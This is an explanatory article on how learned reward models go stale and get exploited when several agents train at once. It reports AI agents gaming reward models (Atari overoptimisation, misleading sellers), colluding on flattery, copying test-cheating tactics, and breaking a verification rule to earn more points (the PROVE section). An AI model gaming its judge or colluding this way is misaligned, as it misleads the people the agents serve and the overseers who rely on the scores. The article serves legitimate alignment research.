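# Stale reward models when several agents learn at once

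## Training several agents on a learned reward

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. Developers use reward models when no formula captures what they want, such as a helpful answer or a fair negotiation, and people could never grade every attempt. They collect a limited number of human judgements, fit the reward model to them, and then train the system on the reward model's scores. The general method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

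A reward model is most reliable when it scores behaviour similar to the examples it was trained on, but agents' behaviour changes as they train. A single agent's behaviour shifts only through its own learning, whereas when several agents learn together, each one also changes the situations the others face. A reward model fitted to early play is soon used to score play that its data did not contain. The model is stale if it is less accurate on current play than it was on the play it was fitted to.

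A "judge" here is any learned scorer that supplies the reward in training, such as a reward model, a classifier or a language model with grading instructions. The judge's score is the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality that the score should measure, which people usually can't observe directly outside of games.

### Fitting a judge

Most reward models are trained on comparisons, because people compare two things more consistently than they score them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. With 700 answers per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

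The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It gives every item a number r and ties the chance of a preference to the difference between two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula predicts that a person will pick A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' Elo points estimates how often one beats the other.

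Fitting the model means estimating rewards from people's choices. For each comparison, the training program takes the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice and computes the loss as minus its natural logarithm. If the model's reward for A is 1 higher than its reward for B, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. The program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

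The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the prediction, and a score of 5 means nothing by itself. For this reason, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues had to rescale their model's output every 100,000 steps in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). A rising average score during training is therefore weak evidence of better behaviour.

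The comparisons also constrain the model only on behaviour that people compared. A tactic that appears in none of the clips still gets a score, which depends on the clips it happens to resemble. Surface features can strongly affect that score. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper, notes that if most of the preferred answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, a Bradley–Terry model may reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant.

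To make a prompted judge, a developer gives an existing language model written instructions and the material to grade, without fitting it to comparisons from the task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, reprints a well-known prompt with instructions to compare two answers impartially, consider qualities such as accuracy and depth, avoid favouring the longer answer or the one that comes first, and give a short explanation before the verdict. The judge's standards come from the model's general training and the prompt.

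A prompted judge can become stale even though it isn't fitted to a dataset of early play. Its developer wrote the instructions with certain behaviour in mind and checked them on the episodes that existed at the time. To update the judge, the developer rewrites the prompt or replaces the underlying model, whereas the owner of a fitted reward model collects new comparisons and refits it.

### The training loop

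An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An episode is one complete run, such as a match or a conversation. In each round of training, the agents play a batch of episodes, the judge scores them, and a learning algorithm changes each policy to make actions that led to high scores more likely. The agents then play the next batch with the changed policies.

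While the agent practised, Christiano and colleagues had people keep comparing clips of its recent behaviour, and the program kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this continual refinement as what distinguishes RLHF from ordinary reinforcement learning, where a designer fixes the objective in advance. Language-model developers have often done these steps in sequence instead. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, to imitate good answers, then fitted a reward model, and finally optimised the policy against that reward model, which stayed fixed while the policy changed.

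To keep the policy from moving too far, developers usually subtract a penalty from the judge's score. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The divergence is the logarithm of each action's new probability divided by its old probability, averaged over the actions that the new policy takes. If an agent used to choose between two moves with equal probability and now picks the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. Practitioners use the term "KL budget" for the divergence they will tolerate in exchange for a higher score.

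### Several learners in one game

The standard mathematical model of several agents in one environment is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) lists its five parts: the number of agents, the possible states, the actions open to each agent, a rule for how the state changes, and a reward function for each agent. State changes and rewards depend on the joint action, which is the combination of actions all the agents take at that moment.

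Suppose two agents on a grid share one point whenever either of them picks up a resource. If the first agent walks away from a resource it can see while the second picks one up elsewhere, the shared point may lead the first agent's learning algorithm to reinforce walking away. Adding agents also increases the number of joint actions a judge may have to score. With ten actions each, two agents have 100 joint actions at every step and five agents have 100,000.

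An agent's best response is the policy that earns it the most reward when the policies of its co-players (the other agents in its episodes) are fixed. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to an opponent that always plays rock is to always play paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can earn more by changing only its own policy. In the same game, the equilibrium is for both players to pick each move at random with probability 1/3. Neither player gains by switching, because any policy wins, loses and draws equally often against an opponent that plays this way.

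Maisonhaute and colleagues distinguish a broad and a narrow sense of self-play. In the broad sense, the agents use the same learning algorithm but may end up with different policies, like two rock-paper-scissors players that start from different random habits. In the narrow sense, an agent plays copies of itself, as a Go program does when one network chooses the moves for both colours. In both cases the training opponent improves along with the agent, which makes self-play attractive but also means that neither side faces a fixed target.

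From one agent's standpoint, the environment keeps changing because its co-players keep learning. This is called non-stationarity. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent might always play paper, scoring 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. If its opponent plays rock 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each, the agent averages 0.4 points a round. If the opponent then switches to playing scissors 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each, the agent's average falls to −0.4, although neither its policy nor the rules have changed. If the agent adapts by favouring rock, the opponent will drift towards paper, and the agent will have to adapt again.

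When several agents learn at once, they break an assumption behind most single-agent algorithms, that the same action in the same state keeps giving the same results on average. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that agents which learn as if alone may never converge, though in practice they sometimes perform well enough. *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents* (2022) gives a small demonstration from computer networking, in which a learning agent at one network node chose where to forward packets. Its rewards were lower and less steady when a second node was also learning than when it learned alone.

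Scoring is reliable in all of these examples. The rules of rock-paper-scissors determine the right winner however strangely the players behave, whereas a learned reward model may score unusual behavior incorrectly.

### What goes out of date

Suppose two language-model agents bargain over a price, one as buyer and one as seller, and a reward model scores both for honest dealing. Developers trained the reward model on comparisons from the first thousand conversations. Weeks later, the seller has learned to present true statements about the goods in a misleading order. Three parts of the training system may now be out of date, and each needs a different repair.

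The judge is a learned reward model, trained on comparisons of early conversations. Few of those conversations contained sequences of true statements that mislead, so the comparisons could hardly teach the judge to penalise them. If an agent later adopts this tactic, the judge may well score it highly because each statement is true. More conversations won't fix this by themselves, because the judge would score those wrongly too. Someone has to supply information about the tactic from a source other than the judge.

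Some algorithms store past episodes in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. If the buffer still holds conversations with the early seller, the buyer is partly practising against an opponent that no longer exists. Stored rewards can also become outdated. Ibarz and colleagues avoided this second problem by storing episodes without rewards and computing the rewards from the reward model when they needed them. The rewards can then come from the latest reward model, but the behaviour in the buffer is still old. The algorithms that made RLHF popular for language models learn mainly from recently generated samples, so old episodes are less of a problem for them.

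The last component is each agent's idea of its co-players. This is sometimes an explicit model that predicts an opponent's moves, but more often it is implicit in a policy that works well against the opponents the agent has met. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a survey, describes algorithms that treat the other agents as part of the environment and more elaborate ones that model them. Our buyer may still bargain as though the seller had not chosen the order of its facts to sway the buyer. Practice against the current seller can correct this without human labels.

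But with practice the buyer learns only what the judge rewards. Much of the multi-agent literature on non-stationarity is about helping agents keep up with one another, for instance by giving them more information about each other during training. Those methods take the reward as given. If the judge overrates statements that are true but misleading, agents that adapt faster will learn to make them sooner.

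### A frozen judge in Atari

The best-known example of a reward model failing in this way comes from Atari games, where the game's own score can be used as the true reward to check against. Ibarz and colleagues first trained agents on nine games, with the reward model learning alongside the agent from up to 6,800 comparisons. In most of their experiments, a program made the comparisons from the hidden game score, so there was no human error. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

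New agents trained on the frozen reward model did not do significantly better than the original procedure in any of the nine games, even though they had a finished model to guide them from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. They found behaviour that the model overrated, and the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed. This is overoptimisation, training past the point where the true reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. The published curves show a single run for each of these three games, so they establish that the collapse happens but are weak evidence of how often. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reprinted the plot from this same experiment as its example of an agent gaming its reward model, and the plot has circulated widely in that form.

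The frozen models came from successful runs, so they had been good enough for the agents trained with them. A plausible explanation is that a new agent, starting from scratch, reached situations that the first agent's comparisons had not covered. Christiano and colleagues had given a similar explanation a year earlier for what happened when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, some of their agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and volleyed endlessly. The researchers attributed this to the changing distribution of situations that the agent visited.

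Ibarz and colleagues found that the agent persistently exploited the reward model only when they stopped collecting new feedback. While annotators kept supplying comparisons, the game score sometimes fell as the predicted reward rose. But once a bad behavior appeared often enough in the agent's play, annotators could rate it lower, and the refitted model stopped rewarding it.

Each of these experiments trained a single agent in games that did not learn. Play could therefore move away from the reward model's data only when the agent's own policy changed, and a steady supply of comparisons could keep up with that change. When co-players also learn, a buyer whose policy hasn't changed can still end up in conversations unlike any in the reward model's data. Anyone training several agents this way needs to keep the reward model accurate while all the policies it scores are changing.

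## How adapting co-players take a judge off its training data

Every agent in an episode affects what the judge has to score. The agents' joint behaviour is the distribution of whole episodes that their current policies produce together. The KL divergence between this distribution and the one in the judge's training data measures how far the episodes have moved, and a short derivation splits it into one share per agent.

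### Each agent's share of the shift

Take the buyer and seller again. Chance and the two agents' choices together produce a conversation, so its probability is a product:

P(episode) = p(s₁) × ∏ₜ [ π_B(bₜ | hₜ) × π_S(cₜ | hₜ) × p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, bₜ, cₜ) ]

The symbol ∏ₜ multiplies the bracket over all turns t. The p terms are the environment's probabilities for the starting state s₁, such as which goods are for sale, and for each later state. The π terms, the only ones that training changes, are the probabilities that the buyer takes action bₜ and the seller takes action cₜ after the history hₜ, everything that has happened so far.

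We can compare new behaviour with old by dividing an episode's probability under the new policies by its probability under the old ones. Suppose that in a one-turn episode the goods are a bicycle with probability 0.2. The probability of the buyer's action has risen from 0.1 to 0.3, and that of the seller's action from 0.05 to 0.2. The episode's probability has therefore risen from 0.001 to 0.012, a factor of 12. This is the buyer's factor of 3 times the seller's factor of 4, since the 0.2 for the bicycle is in both the old and new probabilities and cancels.

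Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over new episodes gives the KL divergence:

KL(new ‖ old) = average over new episodes of Σₜ [ KL_B(hₜ) + KL_S(hₜ) ]

KL_B(hₜ) is the KL divergence of the buyer's new action probabilities from its old ones after the history hₜ, and KL_S(hₜ) is the same for the seller. Each additional agent adds a term. If the agents speak in turn, only the speaker's term can be nonzero, because a silent agent takes the same action with probability 1 under both its old and new policies.

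*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) proves this result for one agent conversing with an environment. It treats the user's replies as part of the environment, so they cancel. When the user is a second learning agent, its replies change too and need their own term. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) proves the sum over any number of agents at a single state.

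The sum holds only if the agents choose their actions independently given the history. *MA-FPPO* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption for teams whose members share one set of network weights, so sharing weights does not rule it out. In self-play, a single network that plays both sides contributes to the sum once for each side. The sum would fail if the agents coordinated through a channel that the history leaves out.

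Suppose the buyer and the seller have each moved 30 nats since the developers fitted the judge. The judge then faces 60 nats of shift, so a typical current conversation is about e⁶⁰, or 10²⁶, times as likely under the current agents as under the original ones. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the divergence of a message is the expected sum of the divergences of its tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time). If each agent writes ten messages of 100 tokens, its 30 nats average only 0.03 nats per token.

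A KL penalty on one agent doesn't limit how far the judge's inputs move from its training data. A developer might hold the buyer to 5 nats while the seller, with no penalty, moves 55, for a total of 60. The buyer's contribution to the total can also grow while its policy stays the same. Suppose the buyer's replies have changed by 20 nats, but only after one unusual opening that the seller uses in 1% of conversations. The buyer then contributes 0.2 nats. If the seller starts using that opening in half of conversations, the buyer contributes 10 nats. To hold the total under a limit δ, *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2020) gives each of N agents a limit of δ/N, which is the simplest form of a joint movement budget.

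A judge can still be accurate when the divergence is large. Agents can move many nats by changing their phrasing, and a judge that ignores phrasing would score them as accurately as before. But only a small divergence guarantees that the mix of conversations has changed little. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the change in any event's probability to the square root of half the divergence. At 0.02 nats, no kind of conversation can have become more than 10 percentage points more common. From 2 nats upwards, the limit is 100 points or more, so the inequality no longer guarantees anything.

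### How the shift grows with the team

Xie and colleagues measured the effect in teams of language models that solve problems by writing in turn into a shared text. They trained the agents one at a time. In the version that needed less computation, all the agents learned from conversations that the team had produced before the first update, so the second agent's data was one update out of date, the third agent's was two updates out of date, and so on. These delays add up to 3 updates for three agents and 28 for eight, so the total grows roughly with the square of the team's size.

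The measurements matched this closely. The researchers computed the training objective on old conversations and on fresh ones, and the gap grew in proportion to the team size raised to the power 1.94. When the team produced new conversations after every update, the exponent was 1.07. Doubling the team would multiply the gap by 3.8 in the first case and by 2.1 in the second. With eight agents, the teams trained on old conversations solved 58.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while the teams trained on fresh ones solved 87.9%.

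In a separate experiment, replacing the weakest member of a trained team with a larger and newer model at first lowered the team's score on another mathematics test by 18%. The other members had learned to work with the old model.

Xie and colleagues rewarded the teams by checking their answers, so the reward was right however strange a conversation became. Their results show how quickly old conversations stop representing a team, but don't measure how well a learned judge scores the new ones. The training data of a judge fitted before the first update goes out of date in the same way, and each additional agent that learns makes it more outdated.

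### Unfamiliar episodes

A judge can go wrong when it has to score episodes unlike those in its training data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) analyse this for a single language model in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They compare the reward model weights that best fit human preferences on the original policy's answers with those that best fit them on the current policy's answers. The original weights can do no better than the current ones on current answers, and the two sets generally match only at the first step of training, before the policy has changed.

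More of the old data doesn't close the gap. This argument assumes that no setting of the weights reproduces human preferences exactly, which is realistic for a network of limited size. Training therefore leaves some errors, and they end up where the data are sparse. For example, a judge that can only count true statements would work on the early conversations, where sellers who told the truth were mostly dealing honestly. It would fail once the seller arranged true statements to mislead, and a million more early conversations would only reinforce the old rule.

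Even a judge that can represent the right rule needs examples to learn it. If one in 10,000 early conversations contained the misleading order, a sample of a thousand would have about a 90% chance of containing no examples of it.

With several agents, an episode can also be unfamiliar to the judge even when each agent's behavior in it is familiar. The early data might pair misleading sellers with suspicious buyers and honest sellers with trusting buyers, but never a misleading seller with a trusting buyer. The judge would then have been trained on every tactic but not on the most harmful combination. The first data set therefore has to cover combinations of policies as well as individual policies.

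A stale reward model can still score well on a test set. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cautions that a reward model's accuracy on other policies' outputs can mislead when those outputs differ much from the current policy's. Held-out comparisons from the early conversations have this defect because the policies have changed since then.

### Familiar actions whose correct score has changed

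A judge can also fail on an input that appeared thousands of times in its training data, because the value of an action can change when co-players change their behavior. If the input leaves out what the other agents did, the judge can only learn the action's average value over their past behavior.

In the stag hunt, a standard game about cooperation, two hunters choose at the same moment between stag and hare. A hunter who chooses stag gets 4 points if the partner also does and 0 if not. A hunter who chooses hare always gets 3. If the partner chooses stag with probability q, choosing stag yields 4q points on average, so it beats hare only when q is above 75%.

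Suppose the judge's only input is one hunter's choice. Its developers fitted it to payoffs from games in which the partner hunted stag 90% of the time, so it scores stag at 3.6 and hare at 3. Those scores stay the same when the partner later changes how often it hunts stag.

| Partner hunts stag | True value of stag | True value of hare | Better choice | Judge's score for stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
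| 90% | 3.6 | 3 | Stag | 3.6 |
| 75% | 3.0 | 3 | Equal | 3.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3 | Hare | 3.6 |

When the partner plays stag only 50% of the time, the judge still ranks stag first, and an agent trained on its scores earns on average 1 point less per game than it could. More of the old data would not correct the ranking. Going from 100 old games of stag to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the 3.6 estimate from 0.12 to 0.012, but the estimate still describes how the partner used to play.

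The KL divergence is also a weak warning sign. If a partner goes from playing stag 90% of the time to 50%, the divergence is 0.51 nats per game. A fall from 90% to 74% is enough to reverse the ranking, but the divergence is only 0.10 nats. A check for unusual inputs would not detect the change either, because the input is still "stag" or "hare".

Fitting a judge to comparisons also discards the size of payoff differences. Suppose people compare finished games and always pick the one with the higher payoff. A successful stag hunt beats hare by 1 point and a failed one loses by 3, but each counts as a single comparison. The judge will therefore score stag above hare whenever the partner hunts stag more than half the time. If the partner hunts stag 60% of the time, stag is worth an average of 2.4 points and hare is worth 3, but a judge fitted to completely fresh comparisons would still rank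 stag first.

How much harm a stale score does depends on why the partner changed. If the same judge also trains the partner, its scores will push the partner back towards stag, and once both hunt stag reliably the old ranking is correct again. The agent loses when something else changes the partner's behaviour, such as a different reward or a fixed schedule of random exploration. A judge fitted on uncooperative play can do lasting damage even when it trains both agents. If it was fitted when partners hunted stag 50% of the time, it scores stag at 2.0, and both agents learn to take hare and get 3 points each instead of 4.

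### What the judge needs as input

Giving the judge both hunters' choices removes the error. A hunter who chooses stag earns a reward of 4 if the other also chooses stag and 0 if the other chooses hare, however often each combination occurs. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) uses the same fact to train critics, which are networks that predict an agent's future reward. When a critic's input includes every agent's action, the environment responds to that input in the same way even as the policies change.

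*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes a breakfast version of the stag hunt. One agent brings cereal, and the reward is 3 if the other brings milk or 0 if it brings vodka. If the second agent chooses at random, a critic whose only input is "cereal" learns a value of 1.5, which matches neither reward.

In longer interactions, the judge needs the history as well as the latest joint action. Whether a buyer was right to accept an offer, for example, may depend on what the seller disclosed ten messages earlier. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that critics that receive only the current state can bias the policy updates, compared with critics that receive the history. Later turns matter too. If a chatbot asks the user for more details instead of answering, a rater can hardly tell whether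 that was the better choice without reading the user's reaction and the chatbot's next answer. Lang and colleagues give this example to explain why they collect preferences between whole conversations.

Some judges have to score an action before its consequences are known. Telling the seller the highest price the buyer would pay may be harmless with one seller and expensive with another, and the conversation so far may not show which seller this is. The judge then needs the co-player's identity, such as a label for the version of the seller's policy. In the stag hunt, such a label would let the judge store 3.6 for the old partner and 2.0 for the new one.

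Adding these inputs doesn't train the judge to score cases missing from its data. If each hunter chose stag 90% of the time, independently of the other, a thousand old games would include about 810 in which both hunted stag and only 10 in which both took hare. Ten games are enough to learn a fixed payoff, but whole conversations have far too many combinations of actions for any data set to cover. Identifying the seller's version in the input has the same limit, because every training update creates a version for which the judge has no data. With a larger input, a familiar action that the judge would have scored wrongly thus often becomes part of an unfamiliar episode. That is still an improvement, because developers can detect unfamiliar episodes and collect labels for them.

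Giving the judge both players' choices also makes the training signal noisier. Against a partner who plays stag half the time, this judge scores stag 4 in half the games and 0 in the other half. The average of 2.0 is right, but each score misses it by 2 points, whereas the narrower judge gives a steady but wrong 3.6. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes how noise passes from critics to policy updates in the same way. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* finds that no type of critic is clearly best across tasks, and recommends one that receives both history and state for an unfamiliar task. The case for accepting the noise is stronger for judges, because a frozen judge has nothing to correct it, while critics keep learning from the actual reward during training.

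### Noise from partners who are still learning

Cooperation can be fragile even when every score is correct. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) studies the stag hunt with known payoffs, where each agent observes both choices and its own reward. It focuses on co-learning noise, the randomness that one agent's exploration and policy updates add to the other's rewards.

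The noise matters most near the threshold. With payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, a partner who hunts stag 72% of the time makes stag worth 2.88, slightly less than the 3 from hare. But the payoff from a single stag hunt has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so after 200 hunts the standard error of the average is around 0.13, about as large as the difference the agent has to detect. A run of bad luck can push an agent towards hare even when its partner cooperates often enough to make stag the better choice. That switch makes stag worse for the partner, who then has reason to switch too.

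Ganguly and colleagues argue that cooperation collapses irreversibly once it falls below the threshold. Their formula doesn't establish this, because in it cooperation decays towards the threshold without crossing it. A collapse could also be reversible, since stag would become the better choice again if the partner returned to 90% cooperation, and an agent that still tried stag now and then could relearn it.

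Their analysis of caution is more convincing. Penalising actions whose payoff varies is an obvious response to an unpredictable partner, but it discourages only cooperation, because only stag's payoff varies. If the agent subtracts a quarter of the standard deviation from each action's average payoff, the partner must hunt stag about 84% of the time, up from 75%, before stag is worth choosing. The researchers propose leaving the payoffs unchanged and making smaller policy updates from stag hunts when the partner is hard to predict.

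The experiments support the proposal only in part. An agent with the smaller updates cooperated steadily, while one trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, fluctuated around hunting stag 63% of the time. The opponent chose its strategy at random at each step and didn't learn, so these runs didn't test co-learning. In another test, agents with no adjustment for risk still hunted stag more than 90% of the time when the partner's noise was 40%, which fits poorly with the predicted collapse. The paper also labels the same setting of its main parameter risk-averse in the theory and risk-seeking in the experiments, which makes the results harder to interpret.

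With known payoffs, a hunter who chose stag receives 0 when the partner defects, and enough zeros will eventually change the hunter's policy. A learned judge may not provide this signal. The judge that receives only the agent's own choice gives 3.6 for every stag hunt, including the ones that fail, so the agent's reward doesn't reflect the partner's change.

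## Why judge errors grow when several agents optimise against them

A judge makes more errors on unfamiliar episodes, and training favours the errors that raise the agents' scores. If a judge overrates some conversations and underrates others by the same amount, the errors cancel out in a random sample. But an agent that learns from those scores will produce more of the overrated conversations and fewer of the underrated ones, so the errors no longer cancel. Researchers have measured this effect carefully for single agents but have much less data on several agents. Simple games show that several agents can exploit a judge in ways that a lone agent can't.

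### The single-agent curve

The standard measurements come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of experiments, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers fitted smaller reward models to its choices. They then trained a language model on the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold score, which served as the true reward.

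As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted this curve:

R(d) = d × (a − b ln d)

R is the gain in true reward over the initial policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current and initial policies. The constants a and b depend on the judge. A larger b makes the true reward peak earlier and lower. In the experiments, larger judges had a smaller b but nearly the same a.

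The true reward peaks where its slope, a − b − b ln d, is zero. This happens at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the true reward is b × d. If a = 1 and b = 0.3, the peak is at d = 10.3, a KL of about 106 nats, and R is about 3.1. The gain falls back to zero at 786 nats, e² (about 7.4) times the KL at the peak. The formula can't be right for very small movements, because its slope becomes infinite at d = 0.

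Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall by itself. If the judge's error is normally distributed, unrelated to the true reward and equally variable, the true reward keeps rising at half the rate of the score. Gao and colleagues think the fall is mainly due to answers unlike the judge's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in that data, so the judge keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that rare but very large errors can have the same effect. If such errors are common enough compared with exceptional quality, then quality falls as the score rises among the top-scoring answers.

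Later experiments support the general shape of the curve. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall with a different family of models. *RePO* (2025) found that the formula also fits a method that learns directly from preferences, when movement is measured differently and GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. The effect of a KL penalty is less settled. In the original experiments, the penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* claims that a larger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL.

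The 2022 experiments didn't yield a clear rule for how the curve depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the largest possible gain in true reward grows with the square root of either the KL or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gains fitted the rule well, although the plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root. Under their rule, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the largest possible gain by only about 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they don't show what happens when a policy trains.

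### Putting several agents on the same curve

The simplest way to extend Gao and colleagues' curve to several agents is to replace the single policy's KL with the joint KL, the sum of the agents' contributions. Suppose each agent stops at 106 nats, the best stopping point for an agent that trains alone, and a and b are unchanged.

| Agents | Joint KL (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 3.1 |
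| 2 | 213 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 425 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 851 | −0.3 |

If eight agents each stopped at the best point for a single agent, they would end up with a lower true reward than when they started. This holds whatever the values of a and b, because with n agents the true reward is the single-agent peak multiplied by √n × (1 − ½ ln n), which is negative for any n above 7.4. To stay at the peak, the eight agents would have to share the 106 nats, about 13 each.

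The extension to joint KL is an assumption, and nobody appears to have published a test of it. One reason to doubt it is that KL doesn't measure optimisation consistently across methods. Gao and colleagues also tried generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, which peaked at a much smaller KL than reinforcement learning did. Training several agents at once may differ from training one by just as much. The table could also be too optimistic, because the models in those experiments weren't capable of deliberately manipulating the judge, and the researchers warn that their curve may fail for models that are.

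Some theory supports counting movement jointly. Aouad and colleagues prove their ceiling on the gain for any method of choosing among options, so it also applies to a team whose policies together choose among whole episodes. With 300,000 comparisons, the ceiling stops rising at a joint KL of about 13 nats, which eight agents would reach after moving less than 2 nats each. But their model treats each episode's quality as independent, while real judges generalise between similar episodes, so the exact figure shouldn't guide a training run. The result also implies only that the gain stops growing, whereas the table shows it falling.

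Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, uses toy models to describe a similar failure. Each agent's influence is below the threshold at which the metric stops tracking the goal, but their combined influence is above it. He compares this to overfishing, where each group sees only the fish in its own region and the whole population collapses once the total catch is too large.

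### Competing for the same error

Competition also rewards agents for finding the judge's errors. Suppose two sellers write pitches for the same product, and each earns a reward when the judge prefers its pitch. The judge overrates misleading pitches, so a seller that misleads wins 60% of the time against an honest one. If both are honest or both mislead, each wins half the time.

A seller does better by misleading customers, whether or not its rival does the same. Misleading raises its win rate from 50% to 60% against an honest rival, and from 40% to 50% against a misleading one. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to mislead. Each then wins half the time, as it would if both were honest, but the customers are worse informed.

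This failure is hard to see in the training scores. When a lone agent exploits a judge, its score rises, which gives the developer something to investigate. Here one seller's gain is the other's loss, so the average win rate stays at 50%. The tactic can also spread to a seller that would never have discovered it alone, since losing 60% of contests is a strong signal to change. Agents can also copy such tactics without further training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents did so when shown solutions that cheated the tests.

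Competition can also correct the judge. If an honest seller could win 70% of contests by exposing its rival's misleading claim, making such claims would no longer be a winning strategy. This works only if the judge can recognise a good rebuttal, and its early data may contain few misleading claims and even fewer rebuttals to them.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and harmful behaviour rose in nine of ten comparisons. Because they measured the increase against untrained models, the experiment can't separate the effect of competition from that of optimising for an audience's approval.

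### Steering a co-player

An agent can also exploit its influence over the situations its co-players meet. Suppose a seller can choose from 100 opening messages that the judge has never seen, and the judge's errors on them are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The error most favourable to the seller will be about 2.5 points. Training will push the seller towards the opening with that error, and the buyer will have to respond to it.

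When the agents are rivals, the seller can benefit from more kinds of judge error. A lone agent tends to avoid anything the judge underrates, so it may miss good options but can't exploit those errors. But if the seller's reward is its score minus the buyer's, underrating the buyer by 2 points helps the seller as much as overrating the seller by 2 points. Giving low scores to anything unfamiliar is a sensible precaution with one agent, but it gives each of two rivals a reason to push the other into unfamiliar situations.

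Manheim lists this as a failure mode in which an opponent selects the cases its victim's model handles badly. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) demonstrated it in simulated physical contests, where trained opponents beat skilled players without really playing the game, by positioning their bodies so that the other player made poor moves. Opponents that moved at random or not at all were also unfamiliar to the players, but did much less harm. The experiments attacked policies and did not include a learned judge, but a judge is also a neural network and may have similar weaknesses. The results suggest that a judge could pass a test on random unfamiliar episodes and still fail on those a co-player has learned to produce.

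### Settling on an error together

Agents that share a reward have no rival with a reason to expose them when they exploit the judge's errors. Suppose a judge gives a buyer and seller one joint score for how well they negotiate. It correctly gives 5 points if both are honest and 4 if only one flatters the other. If both flatter, it gives 7, although the true value is 3.

Neither agent gains by being the first to flatter. But if an agent's partner flatters more than a quarter of the time, flattery earns more on average than honesty. If both always flatter, an agent that returns to honesty reduces the joint score from 7 to 4. A developer who tests the judge by making just one of two honest agents flatter would see the score drop from 5 to 4 and might conclude that the judge penalises flattery.

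Sometimes agents don't have to get past such a threshold. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of language-model agents that completed tasks and then checked each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the full log, but the logs were too long to send, so it should always have rejected the work. However, the shared reward gave 10 points for each verdict that matched whether the work was correct. Since the work was correct about 87% of the time, accepting it unread earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earned 1.3.

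Before any training on the game, both agents accepted unread work in 65% of episodes. They had learned from their notes on earlier episodes that following the rule lost them points. The reward came from a fixed formula rather than a learned judge, but a judge that scored only whether verdicts were right would create the same incentive.

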